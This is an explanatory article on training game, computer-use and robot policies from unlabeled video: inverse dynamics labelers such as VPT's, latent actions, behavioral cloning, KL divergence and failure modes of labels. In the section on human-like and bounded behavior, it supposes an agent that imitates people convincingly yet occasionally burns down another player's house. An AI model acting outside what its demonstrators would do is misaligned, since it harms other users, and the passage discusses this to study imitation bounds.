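# Learning Human Behavior Priors from Unlabeled Video

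## The problem of learning to act from video without action records

Learning behavior priors from unlabeled video is a family of machine learning methods that train a program to operate a game, a computer desktop or a robot from recordings of people doing the same thing. Such recordings are plentiful, but most show only the screen or the scene, not which keys the person pressed, how far the mouse moved, or what movement the person intended. The methods estimate these missing actions and then train a neural network to imitate the people in the videos. Before any training toward a particular goal, the network is a behavior prior, a general guess about what a person would do next.

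Minecraft is a game in which players gather blocks and build with them. A three-second clip might show a player standing in front of a tree as cracks spread across a block of the trunk and the block breaks off as a log. The player would have held down the left mouse button the whole time, but the video file contains only the pictures. When OpenAI introduced a Minecraft system named VPT, it noted that videos record what happened but not the exact mouse movements and keypresses behind it. Language models don't have this problem because the "action" to learn from a page of text is the next word, which is already on the page.

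Holding the attack button matters because an agent acting at random will almost never do it long enough to get a log. The agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) plays at 20 steps a second with an ordinary mouse and keyboard, so a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A program that decides whether to attack by flipping a fair coin at each step would attack 60 times in a row with probability (1/2)^60, or about once in 10^18 tries.

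Developers can pay people to play with a key recorder running, but they do this for only a small share of the data because of the cost. Baker and colleagues estimated that recording about 70,000 hours of play, the scale of their video collection, would cost millions of dollars. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, Standard Intelligence's announcement of the computer-use model FDM-1, reports that the largest open dataset of computer actions held less than 20 hours of video. Robotics also has far more video than recorded actions, and *From Video to Control* by Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describes a further obstacle: the person in the video has a different body from the robot, and the camera often has a different viewpoint. Chess, Go and StarCraft are exceptions because online platforms for those games store the moves.

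### Policies, cloning and dynamics models

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action, given what the agent has seen so far. In symbols, it is π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where aₜ is the action at step t and o₁ to oₜ are the video frames observed up to that step. Halfway through chopping the trunk, a policy might give probability 0.99 to holding the button and 0.01 to releasing it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes past actions and a task among the inputs. The main VPT models have no task input, so a user can't instruct them to collect a log, and they continue as a player might.

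Behavioral cloning trains a policy by supervised learning on recordings of people, called demonstrators. The loss at each step is −ln π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's action, aₜ. If the demonstrator held the button, the loss is 0.01 for a policy that gave holding a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 for a policy that gave it 0.01. Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss. This requires aₜ at every step, which the clip lacks. The loss also does not measure whether the policy succeeds at the task. Zhu points out that cloning rewards agreement with the demonstrations and offers no explicit means of improving on them.

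An inverse dynamics model infers an action from the frames before and after it, by estimating p(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁). For example, if the cracks in a block are deeper in the later frame, the player was holding the button down. This is usually easier than predicting the action from past frames alone, as a policy must. Two players may face the same tree, one wanting wood and the other on the way home, and the policy has to divide its probability between what each would do. The inverse model has the later frame, which shows what the player went on to do. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon et al., 2026) gives two reasons why an inverse model tends to need fewer labeled examples: the true relation between frames and action is often simpler than the demonstrator's policy, and often less random.

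A forward dynamics model runs the other way, predicting the next observation from the present one and an action: p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ). Given the half-cracked trunk and a held button, it predicts a more cracked trunk. (The "FDM" in FDM-1 stands for the same words, but Standard Intelligence uses them for a network that predicts the next action, which is a policy in the usual terminology.)

Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations. The agent acts, a reward function scores the results, and training makes actions that lead to a high total reward more likely. Baker and colleagues rewarded an agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, a tool that skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes to obtain. An agent trained from random initialization never learned to collect logs reliably. Agents that started from a behavior prior got much further, and the best of them made the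 pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute games.

### Measuring how far one policy is from another

Reward training changes a policy, so it helps to have a number for the size of the change. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two policies P and Q in the same situation,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)],

where the sum runs over the possible actions. The result is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order.

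Go back to the half-cut trunk and suppose that people hold the button with probability 0.99 and release it with probability 0.01. After some reward training, an agent does each half the time. Then

D(agent‖people) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

D(people‖agent) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

The two divergences differ because each is an average over the actions of the policy named first. The agent releases the button fifty times as often as people do, and that ratio has a weight of one half in the first line and one hundredth in the second. If people never released the button, D(agent‖people) would be infinite, but D(people‖agent) would be only 0.693.

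With enough data, lowering the behavioral cloning loss is the same as lowering D(people‖agent), the KL divergence with people first, because the two differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Reinforcement learning can also include a KL divergence, as a penalty that grows as the agent moves away from the behavior prior. Baker and colleagues added such a penalty to keep their agent from forgetting skills it had copied.

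### Two ways to supply the missing action

Researchers can turn the tree clip into training data by inferring the real control. They collect some play with the keys recorded, train an inverse dynamics model on it, and run that model over the unlabeled videos. For the clip, a good model outputs "left mouse button down" sixty times. These inferred actions are called pseudo-labels, and behavioral cloning treats them like recorded actions. Morin and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabeled video and a large enough network, the average KL divergence between the demonstrator and the cloned policy is no greater than the average divergence between the true inverse dynamics and the learned model. A small labeling error therefore cannot become a larger policy error, at least in the situations that the demonstrators visited.

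The alternative is to learn codes for actions, called latent actions, and link them to real controls later. An inverse and a forward dynamics model train together on raw video. The inverse model compresses the change between two frames into a small code, and the forward model reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the code. For example, the inverse model might encode the cracking trunk as code 5. A policy can learn to predict code 5 before it is linked to any mouse input, and an action decoder trained on a little labeled data can later translate it into "left mouse button down."

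Both approaches usually end up needing some labeled data or some practice in the real environment, but they need it at different stages and can go wrong in different ways. A labeler trained on Minecraft keypresses has no output that fits a hand folding a towel. A learned code can describe change in any video, but the actor may not have caused some of that change. If a cow wanders past while the player cuts the tree, the code may describe the cow's movement. Zheng and colleagues raise this risk for latent-action methods generally.

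### From Behavioral Cloning from Observation to FDM-1

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, inferred the demonstrator's real controls without human labels. Their agent first acted at random and recorded its actions and their effects. They trained an inverse dynamics model on that record and used it to label the demonstrations with actions, which the agent then learned to imitate. In an optional loop, the agent acted with its new policy and gathered more data to improve both the inverse dynamics model and the policy. The weakness of this method is that random actions hardly ever produce some demonstrated behaviors, such as felling a tree, so the inverse dynamics model gets few examples of them.

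In *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018, published at a conference in 2019), Edwards, Sahni and colleagues trained on the demonstrations before interacting with the environment. They assumed a fixed set of latent actions and had a forward model predict what would happen next for each one. Training corrected only the prediction closest to what really happened, so each latent action came to stand for a different kind of change. They then used a limited number of steps in the real environment to match latent actions to controls. They compared this to watching a friend play a video game and then picking up the joystick. The watcher already knows the goal and the kinds of move, but still has to find the buttons. They tested the method on three classic control problems and a simple platform game, all small environments.

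In 2022, VPT applied this approach at a larger scale. Baker and colleagues replaced the agent's random play with that of paid players, who reach most of the relevant parts of the game, and used just under 2,000 hours of their recorded play to label 70,000 hours of online video. Over the same period, other researchers developed latent actions, which are codes learned from video without action labels. *Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) introduced LAPO, whose codes often clustered by true action across 16 games. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) learned eight latent actions from 30,000 hours of platform-game video. Its main aim was to create a playable world, in which a person picks a code and the model draws the next frame. The paper likens working out what each code does to "learning the buttons on a new controller." Later that year, *Latent Action Pretraining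 from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to robot arms. Its method, LAPA, learns to predict codes from video and then uses a small set of robot recordings to map them to motions.

FDM-1 (2026) returned to real controls, using a labeler trained on 40,000 hours of recorded computer use to label 11 million hours of screen video. Researchers still use both real controls and latent actions. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) turns footage of people into footage of a robot and labels it with an inverse dynamics model. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) compared latent-action methods and found that LAPO was still a strong baseline.

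### Human-like and bounded behavior

The developers of these systems copy people mainly because copying is an efficient way to make a policy competent. As a side effect, the policy might also pick up human habits and limits, such as pausing, looking around, needing time to react, and leaving undone some things that the game would allow. Training for reward might then remove these traits, since a reward for collecting logs depends on the number of logs and not on how the agent got them. The main open question about behavior priors is whether imitation from video has this side effect, and whether later reinforcement learning preserves or erodes it. This question involves two properties that are easy to confuse.

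Behavior is human-like if it is hard to distinguish from human behavior in a stated test, either statistical or with human judges. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) collected hundreds of crowd-sourced judgments of people and agents navigating a video game. The judges could not reliably tell videos of the paper's agent from videos of a person, though they could pick out the baseline agents. This result applies to navigation watched on video, and a different test or choice of people might give a different result. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 work on playing styles in video games, describes human-likeness as a set of overlapping and partly conflicting patterns with no single boundary, and suggests starting from what is clearly not human.

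Behavior is bounded if the agent rarely does what the demonstrators would almost never do in the same situation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) formalizes this idea. Its imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, there is an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts.

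An agent can be human-like without being bounded by what its demonstrators did. For example, it might cut trees with the usual human pauses and glances, but burn down another player's house once every few hours, which no demonstrator did. Judges who watch thirty-second clips would rate it human-like nearly every time.

The reverse case is an agent that always takes the most common human action. At the half-cut trunk, it holds the button and never releases it. None of its individual steps is one that people avoid. But suppose people release the button at one step in a hundred, independently each time. A person would then get through one log without a release about 55 percent of the time, and through a hundred logs in a row about once in 10^26 attempts. Anyone with a record of the agent's keypresses could tell it was a machine. The agent is bounded at each step but not human-like. If we count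 whole events, as Cohen and Hutter do, even its boundedness is doubtful, because people would almost never cut a hundred logs without a release.

The two orders of the KL divergence give very different values for these agents. For the agent that never lets go, D(agent‖people) is only 0.01 per step, while D(people‖agent) is infinite. For the agent that might light a fire, at the moment it could do so, D(agent‖people) is infinite if people never would, and D(people‖agent) is close to zero if the chance of fire at any one step is small. Cloning lowers D(people‖agent), so it penalizes rare acts that no demonstrator would commit very little.

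## Recovering keypresses and mouse movements with an inverse dynamics model

Here, "labeler" means an inverse dynamics model that produces pseudo-labels. VPT's labeler is a good first example because the VPT paper describes its full design and reports tests of how label quality affects the final policy.

### How VPT's labeler works

Baker and colleagues hired players through the freelancing site Upwork for $20 an hour. At first they asked the players only to play normally in Minecraft's survival mode, where a player starts with nothing. A modified version of the game saved an image of the screen 20 times a second and recorded keypresses and mouse movements in a separate file. The labeler's training set contained 1,962 hours of ordinary play and wood-collecting sessions and cost about $40,000.

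The labeler takes 128 consecutive frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, each shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. It outputs an action for each frame, all at once. The first layer combines each frame with the two before it and the two after it, which gives the network a direct measure of what is changing on the screen. Baker and colleagues found this layer extremely important. An image network then condenses each frame into a list of numbers, and four attention layers combine information from earlier and later frames across the window.

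The network has one output per key, which gives the probability that the player was holding that key down. Two more outputs sort horizontal and vertical mouse movement into 11 bins each. The bins are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, because dragging an item into an inventory slot takes more precision than turning to look behind. The training loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the correct answers for all keys and both mouse directions. The training clips had small random changes in color, brightness and angle, a standard way to make a network less sensitive to such differences.

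Predictions near the edge of a window are less reliable. At frame 128, the last in the window, the labeler must predict the action from past frames alone, as a policy would. Baker and colleagues therefore moved the window along each video 64 frames at a time and kept only the middle 64 predictions. Each label therefore uses at least 1.6 seconds of video on either side, except at the start and end of a video.

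The researchers searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. They dropped videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned things such as game consoles or multiplayer games. They then used an image classifier, trained on 8,800 frames labeled by paid workers, to remove segments that showed channel logos, the player's face, or other game modes. About 70,000 hours remained. This filtering matters for the labels as well as for the policy, because console players use controllers and their videos have no keypresses to recover.

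The labeler predicted keypresses with 90.6 percent accuracy on recorded play held back from training. It explained 0.97 of the variance in mouse movement, meaning that its squared errors added up to only 3 percent of the total squared variation in the true movements. The test play came from the same group of contractors as the training play, with the same recorder and fixed graphics settings. Nobody has the true keypresses for the web videos, so the accuracy of the labels that the policy learned from is unknown.

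### Why later frames make the task easier

Suppose a person selects a sentence in a document, presses Cmd+C to copy it, and presses Cmd+V half a minute later. The first keypress changes nothing on the screen, so a model that has only the frames up to that moment can't distinguish copying the sentence from highlighting it while reading. Once the same sentence appears elsewhere in a single step, the labeler can infer that the person pasted it and must have copied it earlier. Standard Intelligence uses this example to explain why the labeler for FDM-1 has to process later frames. VPT's 6.4-second window would be too short to include both keypresses, whereas Standard Intelligence says its own labeler processes minutes of history.

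In fast games, the stretch of future video that helps a labeler is much shorter. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) built a single labeler for many computer games, called the Generalist-IDM, and varied how much future video it received. With no later frames, its keyboard accuracy across six games was 39 percent, and the correlation between predicted and true horizontal mouse movement was 0.11. With 50 milliseconds of future video, the mouse correlation rose to 0.80, but keyboard accuracy rose only to 49 percent. Keyboard accuracy reached 73 percent at 100 milliseconds and changed little after that.

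Baker and colleagues also measured the saving in labeled data: their labeler was about a hundred times as data-efficient as a policy cloned from the same recordings. Morin and colleagues, who trace this kind of advantage to the simplicity and lower randomness of inverse dynamics, state it as an inequality. Write h* for the true inverse dynamics, ĥ for the learned labeler, π* for the demonstrator's policy and π̂ for a policy cloned directly from the labeled data. Their claim is that, for the same number of labeled examples, usually

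average D(h*‖ĥ) < average D(π*‖π̂).

Morin and colleagues support this claim with an argument about mazes and a series of experiments, but they do not prove it, and whether it holds depends on the environment and the demonstrator.

In a maze, each move changes the agent's position by a fixed amount, such as (1, 0) for a step to the right, so a model can recover the action by subtracting the earlier position from the later one. A linear classifier, one of the simplest models in machine learning, can do this in a maze of any size. The policy is much harder to learn because no simple rule gives the correct turn at every position. In mazes of up to 50 by 50 squares, a linear labeler reached perfect accuracy once it had enough examples, but a linear policy never did.

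The simple rule works only because the demonstrator in these experiments never walks into a wall. If he did, his positions before and after the move would be the same, and subtracting them would no longer show which action he took. Real players often bump into things, so the rule would sometimes fail on videos of them.

Randomness is the other part of the explanation. Morin and colleagues used an open grid in which the agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, so that moving right and moving down were equally good. If the demonstrator flips a fair coin at each square, the action has an entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of ln 2 = 0.693 given the present position alone. Given the next position as well, the entropy is zero. More generally,

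H(a | s, s′) ≤ H(a | s),

where s and s′ are the situations before and after the action a, because extra information never raises the average uncertainty. When labeled examples were scarce, the cloned policy earned less reward as the demonstrator became more random, while a policy trained on inferred labels was much less affected. Varying the destination had a similar effect. The policy needed to know where the demonstrator was going, and the labeler did not.

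Morin and colleagues then compared the two approaches on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. Labeling beat direct cloning "by a few orders of magnitude" in nine of them and brought little or no gain in the rest. The gains tended to be larger in games where the character moves only when the player presses something. Momentum, gravity and moving platforms make labeling harder because part of the change between two frames then doesn't come from the player. The unlabeled recordings came from the same experts and games as the labeled ones, which limits how far these results carry over to web video.

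### How much labeled play is enough

A more accurate labeler costs more, so it's useful to know when further accuracy stops improving the policy trained on its labels. Baker and colleagues trained labelers on increasing amounts of contractor play, then used each one to label the same 3,000 or so hours of video of the first few minutes of new games. They trained a fresh policy on each set of labels and counted the items it made.

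Policies crafted nothing unless their labeler had trained on at least 10 hours of play. They made crafting tables, which take several steps, only when the labeler had trained on 50 hours or more. Crafting rates rose quickly up to about 100 hours and then flattened, and Baker and colleagues attributed the remaining differences to noise. They concluded that they could have used about $2,000 worth of recorded play instead of $40,000 worth.

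The 100-hour figure should be treated with caution for two reasons. Each point in the comparison comes from a single training run, and the test measures only crafted items, so labeling errors that don't affect crafting would go unnoticed. For example, if a labeler regularly missed the small taps and twitches players make while waiting, the policy trained on its labels might craft just as many tables but behave less like a person.

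### Labelers for computer use and other games

FDM-1's labeler trained on 40,000 hours of recorded computer use, about twenty times as much as VPT's. The two labelers also differ in design. VPT's decides each key at each frame separately, and when Standard Intelligence tried an ordinary loss of this kind on computer use, typos were extremely common. A likely reason is that separate decisions can contradict each other. Suppose a person pressed "e" once, and the video makes frame 10 and frame 11 equally likely. A model that treats the frames separately gives each a probability of one half. If a program then draws the two labels independently, it gets one "e" half of the time, no "e" a quarter of the time, and "ee" a quarter of the time.

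Standard Intelligence got its best results with masked diffusion. During training, a program hides some of the recorded actions, and the network learns to restore them from the video and the remaining actions. To label a new video, the program starts with every action hidden. The network predicts all of them, the program fixes the most confident predictions, and the network uses those to predict the rest again. The sequence is complete after 16 rounds. The labels fixed early help the network predict the less certain ones. For example, once the program has fixed an "e" at frame 10, the network can lower the probability of a second one at frame 11. In its announcement, Standard Intelligence did not report the labels' accuracy but compared policies trained on them with policies trained on recorded actions.

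The Generalist-IDM of Choi and colleagues outputs timestamped events, such as "press W at 3.42 seconds," so it doesn't have to label every frame in which the player does nothing. It was trained on about 259 hours of play from 20 games, using around $800 of computing time. On the six games in the main comparison, it nearly always beat labelers trained only on the game being tested. In the shooting game Brotato, for example, its keyboard accuracy was 86 percent, compared with 29 percent for the single-game labeler. Choi and colleagues used it to label 1,055 hours of gameplay from YouTube.

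*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits the job between two models. The first goes through a screen recording and marks when each action starts and ends and whether it is a click, drag, scroll, typing or a single keypress. The second examines each marked segment and fills in the details, such as the position of the click or the text typed. Running both models on 39,000 YouTube tutorials produced 1.52 million steps.

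In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) used a simpler labeler that compares two consecutive screenshots and picks one of six actions: click, release, scroll, type, wait or move. To avoid paying people for recordings, they had a program browse live web pages and log about 600,000 of its own actions. The labeler can't solve the copy-and-paste problem because it compares only two screenshots at a time and has no action for keyboard shortcuts.

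*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla et al., 2026) reads players' actions from the screen instead of inferring them. Some people who publish gameplay videos show a small picture of a game controller in a corner of the screen, with each button lighting up as they press it. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of such videos. Their program finds the controller by comparing frames with about 300 templates, crops the image to it, and runs a network that reads the buttons and joystick positions. They trained the network on 8 million artificial frames, made by drawing controllers in random states over game footage. After reading the actions, they masked the controller in the videos so that a policy couldn't learn to copy the actions from it. They also discarded segments in which the player was inactive more than half of the time, which left 40,000 hours from over 1,000 games but removed much ordinary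 human idleness.

A button on an overlay lights up when pressed, even if the press has no effect in the game, so this method records actions that no inverse dynamics model could recover. It works only for people who choose to display a controller. This practice began among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible.

The table below lists the published scores, along with those of an open labeler for Mac screen recordings, p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*. Precision is the share of the actions the labeler predicted that actually happened, recall is the share of real actions that it found, and F1 combines the two into one score. R² is the share of variance explained.

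| Labeler | Training data | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, Baker and colleagues | 1,962 hours of Minecraft | Unseen play by the same contractors | Keypress accuracy 90.6%, mouse R² 0.97 |
| FDM-1, Standard Intelligence | 40,000 hours of computer use | No label test in the announcement | None |
| Generalist-IDM, Choi and colleagues | About 259 hours of 20 games | An unfamiliar game, Battlefield 6 | Keyboard accuracy 48%, horizontal mouse correlation 0.57 |
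| VideoAgentTrek, Lu and colleagues | 154 hours of computer use (for finding actions) | 23 unseen hours from the same source | Precision 0.88, recall 0.70 |
| Watch and Learn, Song and colleagues | 600,000 automated web actions | 600 unseen actions by the same program | Accuracy 91.7% |
| NitroGen, Magne and colleagues | 8 million artificial frames | New recordings of six games | Button accuracy 96%, joystick R² 0.84 |
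| p(doom) | Mac recordings with input logs | 44 hand-checked clips | F1 0.86, mouse R² 0.66 |

These scores can't be ranked against each other because the papers counted correct actions differently. Song and colleagues gave credit for a click only if its position was also right, while Lu and colleagues counted an action as found if the type matched and the times overlapped at all. More importantly, most of the high scores come from test material that closely resembles the training data. For example, the 91.7 percent for Watch and Learn is accuracy on actions a program performed on web pages, but Song and colleagues then applied the labeler to tutorials by people using design, audio and programming software.

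Song and colleagues provide good evidence that label quality matters. They labeled the same tutorials a second time with an existing method, TongUI, which scored 72.3 percent on their test. They then trained the same computer-use agent on each set of labels. Without training on the videos, the agent's success rate on a benchmark of Windows tasks was 18.1 percent. Training raised it to 24.0 percent with the original labels and lowered it to 12.9 percent with TongUI's less accurate ones.

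### Where labels fail

Actions that leave little trace on the screen are the hardest to recover. Lu and colleagues' labeler found 76 percent of clicks and 80 percent of scrolls in the 23 unseen hours, but only 8 percent of single keypresses, which they attribute to "subtle visual evidence." p(doom) warns that its labeler can miss such actions and can also label ones that never happened. A longer window helps when the effect appears later, as with copying and pasting, but not if the person never pastes, because the copy keypress then changes nothing in the video.

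In other cases the effect is visible but could have several causes. A sentence that appears all at once could come from Cmd+V or the Paste command in a menu. In a shooting game, the same turn of the view could come from a small hand movement with a sensitive mouse or a large one with an insensitive mouse. When Choi and colleagues tried the Generalist-IDM on Battlefield 6, the size of its predicted mouse movements was off by a factor of more than three, though their pattern matched the true movements about as well as the predictions of a labeler trained on that game. After they gave it a short sample of play labeled with the true actions, the error in size fell to 7 percent or less. p(doom)'s labeler similarly gets the direction of mouse movements almost exactly right but is much less accurate about the distance.

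An evaluation can easily miss this ambiguity. Lu and colleagues had people check 500 labels from YouTube tutorials and count a label as correct if the action would plausibly have produced the change on the screen. A Cmd+V label would pass even if the person had pasted from the menu. Even by this generous standard, only 65.8 percent of the labels passed. In a separate check on tutorials, the labeler found about 70 percent of the actions. If the two rates apply together, fewer than half of the actions in a typical tutorial end up in the data with plausible details.

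Unfamiliar software makes all of this worse. The Generalist-IDM's keyboard accuracy was 48 percent on Battlefield 6, compared with 62 percent for a labeler trained on that game. On Ogu and the Secret Forest, a two-dimensional adventure game, it was 28 percent, and the labeler trained on that game reached only 12 percent. p(doom)'s labeler was trained on recordings from Macs and can write Cmd where a Windows user pressed Ctrl. NitroGen has a similar problem even though it reads the buttons directly, because players can reassign the buttons on their controllers, so the same button may mean "jump" in one video and "attack" in another. The overlay software also adds a small delay.

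Collecting more video doesn't remove these errors. With unlimited video and a large enough network, Morin and colleagues show that the cloned policy is

π̂(a | s) = Σ v(s′ | s) ĥ(a | s, s′),

where v(s′ | s) is how often the demonstrators went from situation s to situation s′, and the sum runs over all the situations that might come next. In other words, the policy gives each action the probability that the labeler gives it, averaged over what people did next. If the labeler writes Cmd+S for 70 percent of the times that Windows users pressed Ctrl+S, then a policy trained on a million hours of Windows video will press Cmd+S 70 percent of the time when it saves a file.

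Scattered errors harm an agent less than consistent ones, at least if it always takes its most probable action. If the labeler is wrong one time in ten and each mistake is different, the correct action still has by far the highest probability. Consistent errors can change which action is most probable. In the test by Lu and colleagues, people pressed single keys 842 times and the labeler predicted 177 such presses, most of them wrong. A policy that imitated those labels perfectly would press single keys about a fifth as often as people do, and mostly at the wrong moments.

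The damage also depends on what the labels are used for. Choi and colleagues pretrained a robot controller on desktop games, with and without the labeled YouTube videos. Adding the videos raised its success rate from 75.3 to 83.3 percent at navigation but lowered it from 96.6 to 92.2 percent at handling objects. They attribute the drop to a greater need for precise human supervision when handling objects. Precise timing and small movements are also much of what distinguishes a person's play from a machine's. If the labeler never outputs an action that people take, such as a nervous tap on a key that does nothing, the cloned policy's probability for that action falls toward zero and D(people‖policy) grows without limit, even though the agent may do its job just as well.

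## Training a policy to imitate the recovered actions

Once every frame of a video has an action attached, the video can serve as a demonstration for behavioral cloning. For VPT, Baker and colleagues adjusted the weights θ of a policy network to minimize

Σ −ln πθ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where aₜ ~ p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T).

Here p is the labeler, ~ means the action is drawn from the labeler's probabilities, and o_T is the last frame of the video. Only the labeler uses frames from after the action.

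The policy network has nearly the same architecture as the labeler and also has about half a billion weights. Baker and colleagues removed the first layer, which combines each frame with its neighbors, and restricted the attention layers to past frames. Training the policy for 30 epochs (complete passes) on their 70,000 hours of filtered web video took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

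### What VPT's policy did before and after fine-tuning

Baker and colleagues ran the policy in 2,500 one-hour games, each starting in a new world with no items. It chopped down trees, cut the logs into planks and occasionally turned planks into a crafting table, a sequence that takes a proficient player about 50 seconds and 970 actions. It also swam, hunted animals, killed zombies, ate berries and took items from chests in villages. Sometimes it climbed as players do, by jumping and quickly placing a block under itself.

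The policy made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the paid players made 5.44. Some of this gap may come from the videos rather than from poor imitation. A web video can begin many hours into a game, when the player already has a table, but every test game began with nothing.

Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy by continuing the cloning on two smaller, more specific datasets. One was the collection of early-game web videos they had also used to compare labelers. For the other, they asked paid players to start in a new world and build a basic house in ten minutes. The table compares the fine-tuned policies with the original.

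| | Early-game videos | House building |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 3,000 hours, inferred actions | About 420 hours, recorded actions |
| Logs collected | 4.3 times as many | 7 times as many |
| Planks | 6.1 times as many | 59 times as many |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times as many | 213 times as many |
| New items | None | Wooden and stone tools |

The house-building data had a much larger effect, but the reason is unclear because the two datasets differ in both the task and the source of the labels. The increase in crafting tables is too large to count as better imitation alone. If the policy started at 0.19 tables per hour, 213 times as many is about 40 per hour, or seven times the rate of the paid players in ordinary play. Many of the house builders made tools in their first two minutes, and the recordings stopped after 20 minutes at most. A policy that runs for a full hour may keep repeating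 these early steps.

### Removing idle frames

In 35 percent of frames, the people in VPT's data press no key and leave the mouse still. They may be waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between actions or away from the keyboard. Early versions of the policy did nothing far more often, in many cases more than 95 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues don't explain this, but one possible cause is that a still screen is good evidence that the player will also do nothing in the next frame. An agent that learns this pattern and then stops once will see a still screen and tend to stay stopped.

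They solved the problem by deleting idle frames from the training data, which raised all the crafting rates. Deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than deleting all of them, but they discovered this after training their largest models. Magne and colleagues also discarded NitroGen's mostly inactive segments, because a policy trained on their raw data was idle too often.

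This filtering makes the policy more useful but less like the people it copies. Suppose that in some situation people do nothing 35 percent of the time. A perfect imitator of the filtered data always acts, and it takes each action 1/0.65 = 1.54 times as often as people do. D(agent‖people) is ln 1.54 = 0.43, while D(people‖agent) is infinite. People take all of the agent's actions too, but they would hardly ever play for an hour without pausing, as the agent would.

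### Keys that go together

At first, VPT's policy had a separate output for each key, like the labeler. Baker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a situation in which half of all players move forward while attacking, and the other half move left while dropping an item. Each of the four keys is down half of the time, so separate outputs can do no better than give each key a probability of 0.5.

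The agent presses each of the four keys independently with probability 0.5, so all 16 combinations are equally likely. It moves forward and attacks one time in 16, and moves left and drops an item one time in 16. The other 87.5 percent of the time, it does something that no player did, such as moving forward while dropping an item, pressing all four keys, or pressing none. D(people‖agent) is ln(0.5 ÷ 1/16) = ln 8 = 2.08, and D(agent‖people) is infinite. More data wouldn't help, because 0.5 for each key is already the best prediction a network of this form can make.

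The policy assigns a probability to each entry in a single list of key, button and mouse combinations. With 20 keys and buttons and 11 × 11 mouse movements, a full list would have about 127 million entries, and the network's last layer alone would need about 500 billion weights. Baker and colleagues therefore left out combinations that have no use in Minecraft, such as forward with back. They also limited the list to whether the mouse moves and used a second output for where it goes. The resulting list has 3³ × 10 × 2⁴ × 2 + 1 = 8,641 entries (the paper prints 8,461, apparently a slip).

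The new list made little difference to crafting and the other game statistics. However, the policy with separate outputs did nothing far more often, even though its training data contained no idle frames. The four coins show how this can happen, since one of the 16 results is that no key is pressed.

VPT's final policy still chooses some parts of an action independently, such as its step and its turn. If half of all players circled an enemy by stepping left and turning right, and the other half by stepping right and turning left, the policy would step and turn in the same direction half of the time.

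A newer policy, P2P, avoids this by choosing the parts of an action one after another. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained it on 3D games that need many different keys. A large network processes the video once per step. A small network then chooses up to four keys, the horizontal and vertical mouse movement, and up to two mouse buttons, taking its earlier choices into account. In Baker and colleagues' example, such a network can choose "forward" half of the time and always add "attack" when it does. The policy also runs about five times as fast as it would if the large network predicted every part.

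### When the loss and the play disagree

Baker and colleagues measured VPT's loss on web videos and recordings of their paid players that they had not used to train the policy. The loss on web videos fell throughout training, but the loss on the paid players' recordings began to rise after seven epochs. The policy's play did not get worse. The rising loss had suggested it might, because the test games run on the same software as those recordings. The policy's crafting rates leveled off about a third of the way through training, and versions from later in training generally crafted better after fine-tuning.

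Baker and colleagues also trained smaller networks, with 71 million and 248 million weights, for 15 epochs. Surprisingly, the smallest of the three networks had the highest loss on web videos but the lowest loss on the paid players' recordings, and it played best, even making some wooden tools. The order reversed after fine-tuning on house building, when the largest network had the lowest loss and played best. Before fine-tuning, the order of the three networks by loss on the paid players' recordings matched their order by quality of play, but this loss poorly predicted how the largest network's play would change during training.

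"Learning Human Behavior Priors from Unlabeled Video" tentatively suggests that the larger networks learned too much about how web videos look, which hurt them in a game whose pictures look slightly different. If so, fine-tuning on recordings from the same software would quickly correct the mismatch and let the larger networks use their better knowledge of Minecraft. After a few steps of fine-tuning on house building, all three networks improved on the separate recordings of ordinary play, and the largest now did best. This is suggestive, but the networks differed in training length as well as size, and each result comes from one training run.

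Yue and colleagues independently found that small visual differences between training and live frames can greatly affect how well a policy plays. Their policy scored well on recorded play but did badly in live games. They traced part of the gap to video compression, which affected only the training frames, and part to using different programs to shrink the frames in training and in play, even though a person couldn't see the difference. They reduced the gap by using the same program for both and by adding random noise, blur and color changes to the training frames.

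Visual differences can't be the full explanation, however. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, cloned scripted robot movements in simulation, using exact positions instead of pictures and drawing the training and test data from the same source. Success rates generally held steady or rose while the loss on held-out data grew. Stopping training when that loss was lowest would have produced a much worse policy. In two tasks, a policy trained on three to five times as much data did slightly worse.

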